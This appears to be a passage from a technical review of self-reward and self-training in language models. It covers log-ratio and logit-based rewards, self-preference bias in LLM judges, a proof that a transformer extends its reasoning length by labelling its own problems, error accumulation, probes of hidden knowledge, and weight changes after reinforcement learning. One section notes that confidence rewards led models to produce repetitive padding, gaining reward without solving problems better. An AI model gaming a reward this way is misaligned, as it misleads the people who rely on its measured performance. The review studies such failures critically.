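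*From Generic Correlation to Input-Specific Credit in On-Policy Self Distillation* (2026) connects the log-ratio to a judge's score. It assumes, as the agreement condition does, that the model's predictions with and without feedback come from one joint distribution. Summed over a response, the log-ratio then equals log P(f | x, y) − log P(f | x), the pointwise mutual information between the response and the feedback. If f is the statement "this answer is correct", this is the judge's log score minus a constant. In the three-answer example, the values are −0.22, 0.47 and −0.51. The paper also finds that the raw reward can be nearly uniform across tokens, so generic phrases receive about as much credit as problem-specific steps.

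The log-ratio tracks correctness better on some tasks than on others. *Privileged Likelihood Is Not Automatically Value* (2026) reports that on AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, such a score was near chance at separating correct from incorrect solutions. Every training variant that used it for token-level rewards did worse than GRPO with outcome rewards alone. On a set of biology questions, the score separated correct from incorrect answers better, and training succeeded. According to the review *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), privileged information lowered the accuracy of models that reason at length by up to 17% in relative terms. The review considers a full worked solution especially risky, because the student may memorise it instead of learning to solve the problem.

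The log-ratio is also zero wherever the two versions of the model agree, so training with a fixed teacher has a natural end point, whereas a log-probability reward has none until one response has all the probability. In practice the teacher is often a moving average of the student, so the end point moves too and is no longer guaranteed.

### A reward read from the logits

In *Generalist Reward Models*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue that every model trained on next-token prediction already contains a general-purpose reward model. They call its output the endogenous reward. Their argument comes from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from behaviour by assuming the behaviour is close to optimal for that reward.

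They treat the logit Q(s, t) as the long-run value of writing token t after text s. The value of the text itself is V(s) = α log Σ exp(Q(s, t)/α), where the sum runs over all tokens and α is a temperature. If s′ is the text after adding t, the reward for that token is Q(s, t) − V(s′). The softmax formula says that α log π(t | s) = Q(s, t) − V(s), so the reward equals

α log π(t | s) + V(s) − V(s′).

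Adding up these rewards over a response cancels the intermediate V terms. The total is α log π(y | x), plus V for the prompt, minus V at the end, which the paper treats as a constant. Because V for the prompt is the same for every response, the endogenous reward ranks responses to the same prompt exactly as log-probability does. The paper also notes that the total is a sum of log-probabilities up to a term for the prompt.

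The main theorem bounds how far a model falls short of the expert who produced its training data. The bound grows with the square of the response length for the base model, but only linearly after reinforcement learning on the endogenous reward. Both are upper bounds, so the smaller one doesn't guarantee a better model. The theorem also assumes that the expert is more likely to write a response the better it is, so it doesn't prove that high probability indicates quality. When that assumption fails, a highly probable response can be poor, as with the translation model whose most probable output was often an empty sentence.

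The experiments used a different score. Instead of the plain sum, Li and colleagues multiplied the reward of each successive token by a smaller weight, falling by 5% per token in the reinforcement learning run. The first 20 tokens then carry 64% of the weight and the hundredth has a weight of 0.006. With unequal weights, the V terms no longer cancel. The two-token example shows the effect, with α = 1, a V of 2 for the prompt and zero at the end:

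| Response | V after the first token | Token rewards | Plain sum | Second token weighted 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with A, probability 0.30 | 1 | 0.49, 0.31 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Starts with B, probability 0.36 | 5 | −3.92, 4.89 | 0.98 | 0.73 |

The plain sum favours B, as log-probability does, but the weighted sum favours A. The values of V are also partly arbitrary. Adding the same number to every logit at one position changes V there without changing any probabilities, and next-token training doesn't determine that number. The experiments therefore don't test the theorem directly.

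They do allow another comparison between a logit-based score and a prompted one from the same model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. RM-Bench measures how often a score picks the better of two responses:

| Score | Chat | Mathematics | Code | Safety | Hard pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endogenous reward (weighted) | 84.7% | 56.7% | 53.2% | 91.2% | 49.4% |
| Probability of "Yes" when asked if the response is good | 60.1% | 58.5% | 36.8% | 86.4% | 57.8% |

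The endogenous reward and the prompted judge's score clearly don't measure the same thing. The endogenous reward was much better on chat, and the prompted judge was better on the hard pairs. On mathematics, neither was far above the 50% expected from guessing. Small differences between the two scores mean little, because the paper's overall averages for them don't match its averages over the four subjects.

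Li and colleagues nevertheless describe the prompted judge as a special case of their reward. In this case, the "prompt" contains the question, the response being graded and the grading instruction, and the "response" is the single word "Yes". Both scores are log-probabilities, but of different texts. The reduction also drops V for the prompt. This was harmless when all the responses shared a prompt, but here the prompt includes the response being graded, so V can differ between responses.

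Reinforcement learning on the weighted reward raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on five mathematics tests from 33.0% to 38.8%, with a gain of 4.4 points on MATH500. Random rewards had raised this model's MATH500 score by much more, though under different settings, so these gains are weak evidence that the weighted reward tracks correctness.

A trained reward can have similar problems when it comes from a model's probabilities. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin et al., 2026) compares implicit reward models, which compute the reward from a language model's token probabilities, with explicit ones, which have a separate output for it. The implicit models relied more on superficial cues in the wording and often generalised worse, especially to reworded responses. Razin et al. also give evidence against the idea that implicit models fail because they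 can recognise a good answer only if they can generate one.

### Judges that prefer familiar text

If judges favoured text that they would be likely to write themselves, prompted scores would partly follow log-probability. In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025) tested eight models for this tendency, using 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare responses from two models. Each judge gave an explanation and then chose response A or B. Because models often favour one position, the researchers showed the responses in both orders and averaged the judge's probabilities for the two choices.

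They define self-preference bias as how often a judge picks its own response when people preferred it, minus how often it picks the other model's response when people preferred that one. GPT-4 had the largest bias, at 0.52. It agreed with people on 1,852 of the 1,960 pairs where they preferred its response (94.5%), and on 118 of the 278 where they preferred the other model's (42.4%). Vicuna-13B and Koala-13B also had a clear bias. Most of the others were close to zero, and three were slightly negative.

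GPT-4's figure doesn't prove favouritism. People preferred its responses in 88% of these comparisons, so the few losses may include many close calls and mistaken labels. If GPT-4's response were really better in 95% of pairs and people chose wrongly 10% of the time, a perfect judge would agree with them on over 99% of the pairs GPT-4 won and 32% of those it lost, for a bias of 0.67. The raw counts suggest a smaller effect, since GPT-4 picked its own response in 2,012 of the 2,238 pairs, only 52 more than people did.

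Many of the disagreements were about style rather than facts. In one example, a user asked for a list of blue items. GPT-4 preferred its own answer, which began by explaining that it couldn't see the objects around the user, while people preferred GPT-3.5-Turbo's answer, which went straight to the list.

To explain the bias, Wataoka and colleagues measured perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. Perplexity is low when a model assigns high probability to a text. They grouped pairs of responses by their difference in perplexity and compared how often the judge and people preferred response A in each group. They had no perplexities for GPT-4 or GPT-3.5-Turbo, so they could not test the model with the strongest bias. Four of the remaining six models favoured low-perplexity responses more strongly than people did. Llama 2 and Llama 3 models did the same in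 a further test.

When the difference in perplexity was the same, the same four models, acting as judges, chose their own text about as often as other models' text. The paper concludes that judges prefer familiar text, and that their own text tends to be the most familiar.

One model's results show that this can't be the whole explanation. The judge oasst-pythia-12B favoured low-perplexity text more than people did, and its own responses had lower perplexity than other models' responses. It should therefore have favoured its own responses, but its measured bias was slightly negative. The evidence is also correlational, because the researchers didn't change a response's perplexity while keeping its quality the same. Judges may be reacting to another feature that familiar text shares, such as a particular style.

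Perplexity is normalised by length, so a preference for low perplexity is different from a preference for high log-probability. A response of 50 tokens with a perplexity of 3 has a log-probability of −55, while one of 200 tokens with a perplexity of 2 has a log-probability of −139. A judge that favours familiar text would prefer the second response despite its lower log-probability. These findings therefore link prompted scores to length-normalised log-probability, for which the 2024 theory has no guarantee.

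### When a judge can overrule the base model

How much a preference for familiar text matters in a self-reward loop depends on how strong it is compared with the judge's sense of quality. A simple calculation, not taken from any of these papers, makes this concrete. Suppose that the judge's log score is a · log π(y | x) plus a separate term for quality. Take a wrong answer that the model prefers and a correct one. Let L be the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, and let q be the correct answer's advantage in the quality term. Training on the log score with β = 1 changes L to

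L + aL − q.

The wrong answer's lead, L, shrinks only if q is greater than aL. The judge's bias towards the wrong answer then shrinks too, and the correct answer eventually overtakes the wrong one. If q is smaller than aL, L grows in every round. Best-of-N sampling has the same threshold, because the correct answer gets the higher score only when q exceeds aL.

The table shows the correct answer's share of the two answers' combined probability. The wrong answer starts with a probability of 0.5 and the correct one with 0.3, and the quality term makes the correct answer's score 1.5 times as high.

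| Round | a = 0 | a = 0.5 | a = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.22 |

With these numbers, the correct answer eventually wins if a is below about 0.79. A preference for familiar text weaker than that only delays the correction, while a stronger one prevents it. The calculation keeps a and q fixed, but in a real loop the judge changes with the model, so both values could drift. The perplexity experiments don't give a value for a, because they measured how often a judge preferred a response, not how its score changed.

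The size of q depends on the task. In the Countdown task, the judge could check the arithmetic, so a correct expression could earn a much higher score no matter how unlikely the model was to write it. In the Self-Refine experiments, ChatGPT approved nearly all of its own mathematics solutions, so q is close to zero. If q is zero for every pair of responses and a is positive, the agreement condition holds exactly. The theorems about log-probability then apply to the judge, but its scores add no information beyond the model's probabilities.

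## A proof that a transformer can extend itself by self-training (November 2025)

The 2024 theory of sharpening also left open what representations a network learns when it trains on its own outputs. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2025), by a different group, answers this for one small transformer and one family of reasoning problems. It proves that gradient descent teaches the network to look up the right information at each step. Training on its own answers then strengthens this lookup enough for the network to solve problems twice as long. The network never scores its answers, so the result is about self-training, not self-reward.

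### Following a value through a chain of steps

Attention performs the lookup by taking a weighted average of the items in the context. The weights come from relevance scores and sum to one.

The proof uses a state-tracking task called LEGO, in which a value changes step by step. A problem of length three might consist of the rules b = a + 2, c = b + 5 and d = c + 3, and the starting value a = 1. All sums are modulo 6, so counting returns to 0 after 5. The model has to write b = 3, c = 2 and d = 5, one answer at a time. To write d = 5, it needs only the rule d = c + 3 and its latest answer, c = 2.

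The network has one attention layer followed by a feed-forward network, and each clause (a rule or an answer) enters as a single item. It has no positional encoding, which normally marks each item's place in the sequence, so it has to find clauses by their content. The attention layer can learn two tables of scores, which compare the variable in the latest answer with the variable on the right-hand side of each rule and with the variable in each answer, respectively. In the example, the latest answer contains c, and so do both of the clauses that the next step needs. The network can therefore solve the task by attending to clauses in which the same variable appears in the right place.

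Besides additions, the actions can be arbitrary permutations of the values. Tracking permutations of five or more values is a standard example of a problem that seems to require many sequential steps. A transformer of fixed depth that answers directly probably can't solve it for long chains, but one that writes out the intermediate answers can. Earlier work had shown that weights for doing this exist, and Huang, Wen and colleagues prove that gradient descent finds them.

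### How training concentrates attention

Training starts with one-step problems and correct labels. The context then contains only two clauses, one rule and one value. Both are relevant, so attention can be split evenly between them while the feed-forward network learns the operation. For additions, the network learns a separate neuron for each pair of an action and a value. A matching action or value adds its attention weight times a large number B to the neuron's input, and a mismatch subtracts it. With half of the attention on each clause, a neuron receives B if both match, zero if one matches and −B if neither does.

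The next stage freezes the feed-forward network and trains attention on two-step problems. Take the rules b = a + 2 and c = b + 5 with a = 1. If attention is spread evenly, each of the three clauses gets a third of the weight. The neurons for "add 2 to 1" and "add 5 to 1" then each receive (B − B + B)/3, or B/3, so the answers b = 3 and b = 0 tie. More attention to the rule with a on its right-hand side would break the tie, so gradient descent increases that attention first.

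At the second step, this link favours the rule c = b + 5, but the network still doesn't distinguish between the old value and the new one when adding 5. Gradient descent therefore strengthens the other link, from the variable in the latest answer to that answer. If one link becomes too strong relative to the other, a wrong answer becomes more probable, and the resulting gradient brings their strengths back towards balance.

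The tables could store links between particular pairs of different variables, but the scores that link a variable to itself dominate because they change much more often when there are many variables. The score that links b to itself changes whenever b is the current variable, while the score that links b to a changes only when both variables appear in the right roles.

Huang, Wen and colleagues call the result attention concentration. They measure it by the share of attention that goes to clauses other than the two relevant ones. The smaller this share, the better a network handles long problems, because every extra clause takes some attention. The table illustrates this for the last step of a problem, assuming each relevant clause has 1,000 or 50 times the weight of an irrelevant one.

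| Problem length | Irrelevant clauses | Leak at 1,000 times the weight | Leak at 50 times the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.1% | 2% |
| 4 | 6 | 0.3% | 6% |
| 8 | 14 | 0.7% | 12% |
| 64 | 126 | 6% | 56% |

For additions, the proof shows that training on one- and two-step problems limits the leak to order d^(−c), where d is the vocabulary size and c is a constant between 0 and 1. The transformer can then solve problems of length up to order d^c without further training. The feed-forward network needs no adjustment for longer problems, because it still applies one action to one value.

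### Why permutations are harder

Additions modulo 6 are "simply transitive", meaning exactly one of them takes any given value to any other. The permutations of five values are not, since 24 of the 120 send 1 to 3. If the correct rule sends 1 to 3, another rule in the context may do the same, and Huang, Wen and colleagues call such a rule a distractor. Attending to a distractor still gives the right next value, so the loss doesn't penalise it. Training can therefore converge while a noticeable share of attention still goes to the wrong clauses.

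The number of distractors can't be the whole explanation, because a random permutation of n values and a random addition modulo n each send 1 to 3 with probability 1/n. The proof also relies on a difference in the feed-forward network. With permutations, one neuron handles all 24 actions that lead from one value to another. It responds strongly to the action but only weakly to the correct value, and mostly uses the value to rule out wrong answers. This imbalance makes it harder to keep the two attention links equally strong.

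For permutations, the theorem guarantees only that the leak is below a small constant, which is enough to double the length. Huang, Wen and colleagues describe the network as generalising only to a constant multiple of its training length, but the theorem doesn't prove that it must fail on longer problems. They say a stronger guarantee would be difficult to prove directly.

### Doubling the length with self-made labels

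Instead, they let the network extend its range in stages:

1. The feed-forward network learns one-step problems from correct labels.
2. Attention learns two-step problems, also from correct labels. The network can now solve problems of length 4.
3. The network labels problems of length 4 by writing the most probable answer at each step. Attention trains on these labels until the loss is very small, and the network can then solve length 8.
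4. The same procedure repeats with lengths 8, 16 and so on. At stage k, the network trains on problems of length 2^k and then solves length 2^(k+1).

Each variable appears only once in a chain, so the number of variables limits its length. With 1,000 variables, nine stages are enough to reach the longest possible problem, and eight of them use the network's own labels. The number of stages grows as log d.

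At every stage of training in the proof, the loss covers only the value in the second answer, which is narrower than "learning from its own reasoning" suggests. The problems still get harder because the network has to find the same two clauses among more and more rules. Every later step uses the same lookup, so improving it at the second step improves it in those steps too.

Doubling the problem length works because the number of irrelevant clauses grows by a limited factor. The context contains L irrelevant clauses when the network predicts the second answer in a problem of length L, and 4L − 2 at the last step of a problem of length 2L. The leak can therefore grow to at most about four times its size, for example from 0.25% to 1%. At 1%, the network still gives the correct answer almost all of the probability, so its labels for the longer problems are correct. Training on these labels brings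 the leak back down to 0.25% before the next doubling.

As the first section explained, training on unscored samples should do nothing. This scheme avoids that problem by training on the most probable answer at each step instead of a random sample. If the network gives the correct answer a probability of 0.99, the label sets it to 1, and training on the label raises the network's probability further. This amounts to sharpening one clause at a time, although the network never compares or scores whole responses. The longer problems come from outside the network and provide cases where its attention still needs to improve.

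### Experiments with additions and permutations

Huang, Wen and colleagues tested the theory on addition modulo 6 (the cyclic group C₆) and on permutations of five values (the symmetric group S₅). They trained networks with one layer and two attention heads on problems of length 5. Their test was stricter than the theorem's because the network had to use its own earlier answers and get every one right, whereas the theorem supplies the correct earlier answers at each step.

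A network trained only at length 5 was nearly perfect on additions up to length 160, but on permutations it could solve problems only a few times longer than those in training. The researchers then applied the doubling scheme, using labels the network had produced itself at lengths 10, 20 and 40. After the third round, the network was also nearly perfect on permutations up to length 160.

On problems of the training length, the network's attention concentrated on the expected rule and the latest answer. When the rules were shuffled, attention followed the shared variable to its new position, so the network had learned to search by content.

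The measurements on longer problems fit the theory less well. For permutations, attention to the correct rule fell as the problems got longer, as expected. For additions, attention to the rule held steady but attention to the latest answer fell sharply, with no visible loss of accuracy. In the proof for additions, by contrast, these two attention links stay balanced. Huang, Wen and colleagues conjecture that reliable attention to the rule matters most for long problems, but their theorem doesn't establish this.

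### How wrong labels accumulate

The doubling scheme follows earlier experiments by Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*. Most of these experiments used a six-layer transformer with 14 million parameters, also without positional encoding. The model first trained on problems paired with correct answers, then on slightly harder problems paired with answers it had generated.

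In the addition task, the digits were in reverse order so that the model could carry as it wrote. The model first trained on two million correct sums of numbers with up to 16 digits. Each round then added 50,000 sums of numbers one digit longer, which the model had labelled itself. It eventually added numbers of up to 100 digits almost perfectly. On a second task, copying strings of digits, it went from 10 characters to more than 120. Neither task needed a filter to remove wrong labels.

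Such long runs are possible only if very few errors carry over. If accuracy fell by even 1% of its current level per round, it would drop to 43% over the 84 rounds needed to go from 16 to 100 digits. Accuracy collapsed on harder tasks. In ordinary addition, for instance, it deteriorated after a few rounds.

Lee and colleagues used two filters to prevent this, neither of which needs the correct answers. The first removes answers that are much shorter than the longest in the same batch, because wrong answers often leave out digits or steps. With this filter, the model stayed above 98% accuracy on ordinary addition up to 70 digits. The filter still relies on some human knowledge, since it assumes that problems of similar difficulty have answers of similar length.

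The second filter is a vote. For multiplication, the researchers trained five models from different random seeds and kept an answer only if at least four agreed on it. On products of a five-digit and a six-digit number, the average model was right 31% of the time, while 93.3% of the answers that passed the vote were correct. After seven rounds without filters, accuracy on products of two six-digit numbers was 13.7%. With both filters it was nearly perfect, and by round 31 the models could multiply nine-digit numbers.

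This vote resembles a majority-vote reward, but it compares separately trained models instead of several samples from one model. Because the models start from different random seeds, they are less likely to all make the same mistake. On mazes, a vote among three models worked about as well as a program that checked the paths. Voting among samples from a single model might not work as well, because they can all contain the same error.

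Lee and colleagues call it an "error avalanche" when wrong labels lower accuracy in the next round, which then produces more wrong labels. To test how much error training could tolerate, they added artificial mistakes to the labels for reversed addition. Accuracy held up to a threshold and then crashed. Runs tolerated more errors in round 20 than in round 5. Realistic mistakes, such as dropping a digit or getting one wrong by 1, did more damage than replacing the whole answer with a random number. Consistent mistakes have a pattern that the model can learn, unlike random answers.

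The model also didn't correct its old mistakes. Its accuracy on the 19-digit problems it had labelled wrongly fell further in later rounds, even while it was learning to solve longer problems. It could memorise some wrong answers as exceptions and still learn the general procedure, as long as there weren't too many.

The difficulty also had to rise slowly. For multiplication, moving directly from five-digit to six-digit numbers worked poorly, so the researchers lengthened one number at a time. A faster schedule reached ten-digit multiplication in 19 rounds instead of 41. But they chose the problems for their faster schedules based on test accuracy, which can't be measured without correct answers.

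### What the theorem assumes

The theorem of Huang, Wen and colleagues avoids the error avalanche by starting with almost no errors. The network learns the operation and the first version of the lookup from correct labels, and every set of labels it then generates is also correct. The later stages would not correct a wrong operation. If the network had learned that 3 + 5 is 1 modulo 6 instead of 2, its labels would repeat the mistake, and attention could still concentrate on the two clauses that lead to it.

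The network already attends to matching variables after the supervised stages, and self-training strengthens that pattern without creating a new one. Similarly, in the earlier theory for kernel learners, self-distillation could only reweight existing patterns. This result is partly due to the setup, because the feed-forward network stays frozen during self-training and attention can learn only two of the 25 possible tables that compare one part of a clause with another. A network that could change all its weights might learn something else.

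The proof also simplifies the network by capping the outputs, starting each symbol with a vector unrelated to the others, and training the two parts of the network in turn. It describes what happens as the vocabulary size d becomes extremely large, while the number of values grows only as log log d / log log log d. With a constant of 1, that ratio would reach five only once d had more than 100,000 digits. The S₅ experiment therefore tests whether the mechanism appears in practice, far outside the range where the asymptotic argument applies.

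### Later proofs that include a self-score

Adding a self-score would matter most when some of the network's answers are wrong, which is the case this theorem excludes. *Co-RL* analyses that case for majority votes. *Co-RL* (2026) considers a question with one correct and one incorrect answer, where the model gives the correct answer with probability p. With three samples per vote, its equation for training simplifies to

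dp/dt = √2 · η · p²(1 − p)²(2p − 1),

where η is the learning rate. The right-hand side is positive when p is above one half and negative when it is below. A model that starts at 0.6 therefore moves towards always being right, and one that starts at 0.4 towards always being wrong. Using more samples changes the speed but not the direction. As an alternative, the paper has models supply labels for one another, much as Lee and colleagues combined several models in their vote.

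*The Race Is Decided Early!* (2026) also studies the majority-vote reward, describing training as a race between the leading answers in a fixed set. These analyses, like the earlier convergence theorem by He and colleagues, predict which answer wins but don't show how a transformer's attention changes during training. The theory by Liu and colleagues doesn't track attention either, and its filter is an outside verifier. A proof that tracks attention while the network trains on its own scores would have to combine the two approaches without assuming that the labels are correct. An October 2026 study of shared parameters moves toward such a proof by training a small transformer on majority votes.

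## What self-training changes inside large models (2025–2026)

Huang, Wen and colleagues could follow every attention score in their proof because their network had a single attention layer. Doing the same for models with billions of weights isn't feasible, so researchers search the activations for particular information or compare a model before and after training. Most of these comparisons use models trained with rewards based on correct answers or human preferences, so they are only indirect evidence about self-reward.

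### Correct answers that a model ranks first but doesn't write

Self-reward loops are supposed to extract hidden knowledge. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) tested whether such knowledge exists in three instruction-tuned models (Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B). They asked the models roughly 1,700 factual questions that are hard to guess, such as who wrote a certain book. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question, used another model to grade them, and added the correct answer if it was not among them.

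They measure knowledge relative to a method of scoring answers. For each question, they pair every correct answer with every incorrect one and count how often the correct answer scores higher. Three of the four scores use only output probabilities: the probability of the answer, that probability normalised by length, and the probability of the verdict "correct" when a prompt asks the model to check the answer. The fourth comes from a linear probe, a small classifier that takes the model's activations at one layer after the model has processed the question and answer, computes a weighted sum of them, and converts it into a probability.

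The researchers trained the probe on 2,000 other questions that the model answered correctly. For each question, the correct example was the model's greedy answer, and the incorrect example was a wrong answer sampled at high temperature. They chose questions the model could answer so that the probe would learn to tell right answers from wrong ones rather than familiar questions from unfamiliar ones.

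One test question asks which company makes the Volvo B58. It is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. These are Gemma's scores:

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of the answer | Probability of the verdict "correct" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
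| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs ranked correctly | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

The probe ranks every pair correctly, although it gives even the best answer less than an even chance of being right.

The probe also ranked answers best on average for all three models and all four question types. Its score was on average 40% higher than that of the best output-based method, with a gap of 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. The prompted verdict was always the best of the three output-based scores. On these questions, a prompted self-score therefore ranks answers better than log-probability does, but it misses some information present in the activations.

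The probe wasn't trained on the test facts, so its information about them must come from the model. On 7.2% of questions, the model never produced a correct answer in 1,000 samples and gave the true one a probability below 1%, yet the probe ranked the true answer above every incorrect one. Because the probe's correct training examples were the model's top answers, it could have learned only to detect how likely an answer is. It would then have ranked these true answers near the bottom.

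Log-probability sharpening would make such answers even rarer. In the Volvo example, "BMW" is about 63 times as probable as "Volvo", and one round at β = 1 would raise that ratio to about 4,000. A better score alone wouldn't solve the problem, because a loop can only reward answers it samples.

Gekhman and colleagues also used the scores to pick one answer from the 1,000 samples. The table gives average accuracy over the three models.

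| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random sample | 13.3% |
| Greedy decoding | 21.2% |
| Majority vote | 22.0% |
| Highest probability | 22.3% |
| Highest probe score | 23.7% |
| Highest probe score, with the true answer added | 32.0% |
| Perfect selection from the samples | 44.3% |

Selecting answers with the probe is only 2.5 points more accurate than greedy decoding, a small gain compared with the probe's advantage in ranking. Adding the true answer to the candidates raises the probe's accuracy by another 8.3 points, so sampling's failure to produce the true answer is a major obstacle. Perfect selection from the samples would be much more accurate than the probe, but some of the correct samples may be correct only by chance, with nothing in the model to distinguish them from wrong answers.

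These results support the hidden-knowledge hypothesis for factual recall in models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They don't show that a self-reward loop can reach this knowledge, because the probe learned from correct labels.

### Rewards taken from activations

*Silence the Judge* (2026) describes rewards computed from a model's activations, without labels. In the simplest version, the model writes a group of responses, and the method rescales each response's hidden state (its vector of activations) to length one, averages these vectors, and gives higher rewards to responses closer to the average. This is similar to a majority vote, except that it measures agreement between activations instead of final answers. It probably has the same weakness as majority voting, since the average will lie near the wrong responses if most responses make the same mistake.

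Such rewards work best when correct and incorrect responses have clearly different activations. *CLUE* (2025) reports that this separation is stronger in models trained with reinforcement learning than in models trained only by supervised fine-tuning or distillation. Using Polaris-4B's activations to select among answers written by Qwen3-4B gave 83.3% accuracy, compared with 80.0% using Qwen3-4B's own activations. Polaris-4B was made by training Qwen3-4B with reinforcement learning, so this is close to a before-and-after comparison. However, on a test of 30 questions, a difference of 3.3 points would be a single question. The rewards used to train Polaris-4B also came from outside the model.

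### Information that is present but unused

A probe shows that information is decodable, meaning it can be read from the network's activations. The information is causal if changing it also changes the output. Information can be decodable without being causal, just as a speedometer shows a car's speed but moving the needle doesn't make the car go faster. Researchers often test for causality by steering, which means adding a vector to the activations while the model runs and measuring the effect on its output.

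*From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) made this distinction for two quantities related to confidence, surprise and entropy. The surprise of a token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it, so a token with probability 0.5 has a surprise of 0.69 and one with probability 0.01 has a surprise of 4.6. Entropy is the average surprise over all possible next tokens, weighted by the probabilities the model gives them. The most detailed experiments used the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-70B.

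They binned the layer 21 activations by the surprise of the latest token and averaged each bin. They did the same for the entropy of the next prediction and several related quantities. The averages for each quantity formed an ordered curve, so its value can be estimated from an activation's position along the curve.

On ordinary web text, most of these curves pointed in similar directions in the base and instruction-tuned models. But when the tuned model processed its own responses, its curves were nearly perpendicular to the base model's. A control experiment kept the tuned model and chat format but used another model's responses. The directions again differed almost as much, which suggests that the source of the text matters more than its format.

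The evidence is less clear on how much the shapes of the curves changed. G. and Lindsey compared them using centered kernel alignment (CKA), which equals 1 when two sets of activations have the same geometry up to rotation and overall scale, so two straight lines with matching spacing have a CKA of 1 even if they are perpendicular. They report values of 0.2 to 0.5 in the main text for the base model and the tuned model on its own text, but at least 0.79 in the appendix for six of the eight quantities.

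Steering the model along the entropy curve had almost no effect. Moving through bins from 0 to 0.93 nats (units of entropy with natural logarithms) changed the output entropy by only 0.04 nats in chat and 0.06 on web text. Steering along the surprise curve changed output entropy by about as much as the difference between the bins. The two tests used different layers and steering strengths, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. The entropy encoding is therefore mostly not causal, unlike the surprise encoding, although both can be decoded.

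They also kept a context fixed, appended a single token drawn from the model's predictions, and measured how the entropy changed at the next position. If S is the surprise of the new token, H the entropy before it and H′ the entropy after it, the approximate relationship was

(H′ − H)/H = a · (S − H)/H + b.

The value of a was similar in all conditions, while b was near zero on web text and clearly negative in chat. With illustrative values of a = 0.5, b = −0.2 and H = 1, a token with the expected surprise of 1 lowers entropy to 0.8, and one with a surprise of 2 raises it to 1.3. A model in chat therefore tends to become more confident as it writes, even when its token choices are no more predictable than expected.

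This mechanism could help explain why the confidence rewards that He and colleagues studied led to repetitive padding. Predictable tokens have low surprise, which lowers the entropy of later predictions, so a model rewarded for low entropy can get more reward without solving the problem any better. G. and Lindsey didn't test models trained with such rewards, so this link is only a hypothesis.

In a comparison of training stages, the base version of OLMo-3-32B was about equally confident on its own text and on text by other models. Supervised fine-tuning made it more confident on its own text when that text appeared as the assistant's response. Preference training extended the effect to other formats, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards then strengthened it. A model can therefore become more confident on its own text before any reinforcement learning on its own samples.

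In another experiment, G. and Lindsey asked the model whether researchers had written the beginning of its response. Replacing the stored activations for the user's question could reverse its answer. Replacing only the directions that encode entropy and surprise left the answer unchanged, while replacing only the remaining directions reproduced the whole effect. The model's verbal report therefore used different internal information from its output confidence. The task concerned authorship, not correctness, but it shows one way a prompted score and a logit-based score can differ within the same network.

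Some directions keep their function through post-training. Du (2025) reports in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* that the direction separating true from false statements is very similar in base and post-trained models, and that the direction found in one can be used to steer the other. The direction associated with refusing a request changes more and transfers less well. Du also found that entropy neurons, which earlier researchers had linked to confidence, couldn't account for the difference in confidence between base and post-trained models.

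### How much reinforcement learning changes the weights

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared published models before and after reinforcement learning. Between 68.5% and 96% of the weights were unchanged, versus 6% to 15% after supervised fine-tuning. The changed weights were scattered through nearly all the layers. When two runs used different random seeds, about 60% of the weights changed in one run also changed in the other, compared with 37% expected by chance.

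They attribute the small number of changes mainly to training on text that the model already finds likely:

| Starting model | Training | Close to the model's own distribution? | Unchanged weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Fine-tuning on selected samples of its own | Yes | 91.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | The same, repeated over rounds | Yes | 69.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Ordinary supervised fine-tuning | No | 6.8% |
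| Zephyr-7B | DPO on unfamiliar text | No | 7.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | DPO after fine-tuning on similar text | Yes | 81.4% |

The first two rows are self-training results, the closest in the table to a self-reward loop. The pattern held there even though the training step was supervised fine-tuning.

However, the percentages depend on how the computer stores the weights. These models use bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Near 0.01, neighbouring values are about 0.00006 apart, so rounding removes any change smaller than half that gap. Mukherjee and colleagues also treated two weights as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001. For a weight of 0.0001, this ignores changes of up to 10%, even though bfloat16 can represent them.

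In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) corrected for this with a tolerance proportional to each weight's size. They found that 36% to 92% of weights were unchanged after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% after supervised fine-tuning. The contrast remained, but most of the apparent sparsity disappeared when they raised the learning rate enough for small updates to survive rounding. Many weights that look unchanged therefore receive updates too small to store. Published models also differ in learning rate, which could explain part of the contrast between the two kinds of training.

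Zhu and colleagues think where the changes occur matters more than how many there are. A weight matrix is a sum of simple patterns of different strengths, and its "principal" weights are the entries that contribute most to the strongest patterns. Reinforcement learning changed these weights less often than chance would predict and left the strongest patterns nearly intact, while supervised fine-tuning altered those patterns much more. Training progressed slowly when it updated only principal weights. Updating only the non-principal weights and any small principal ones, about 70% of the total, closely matched full training.

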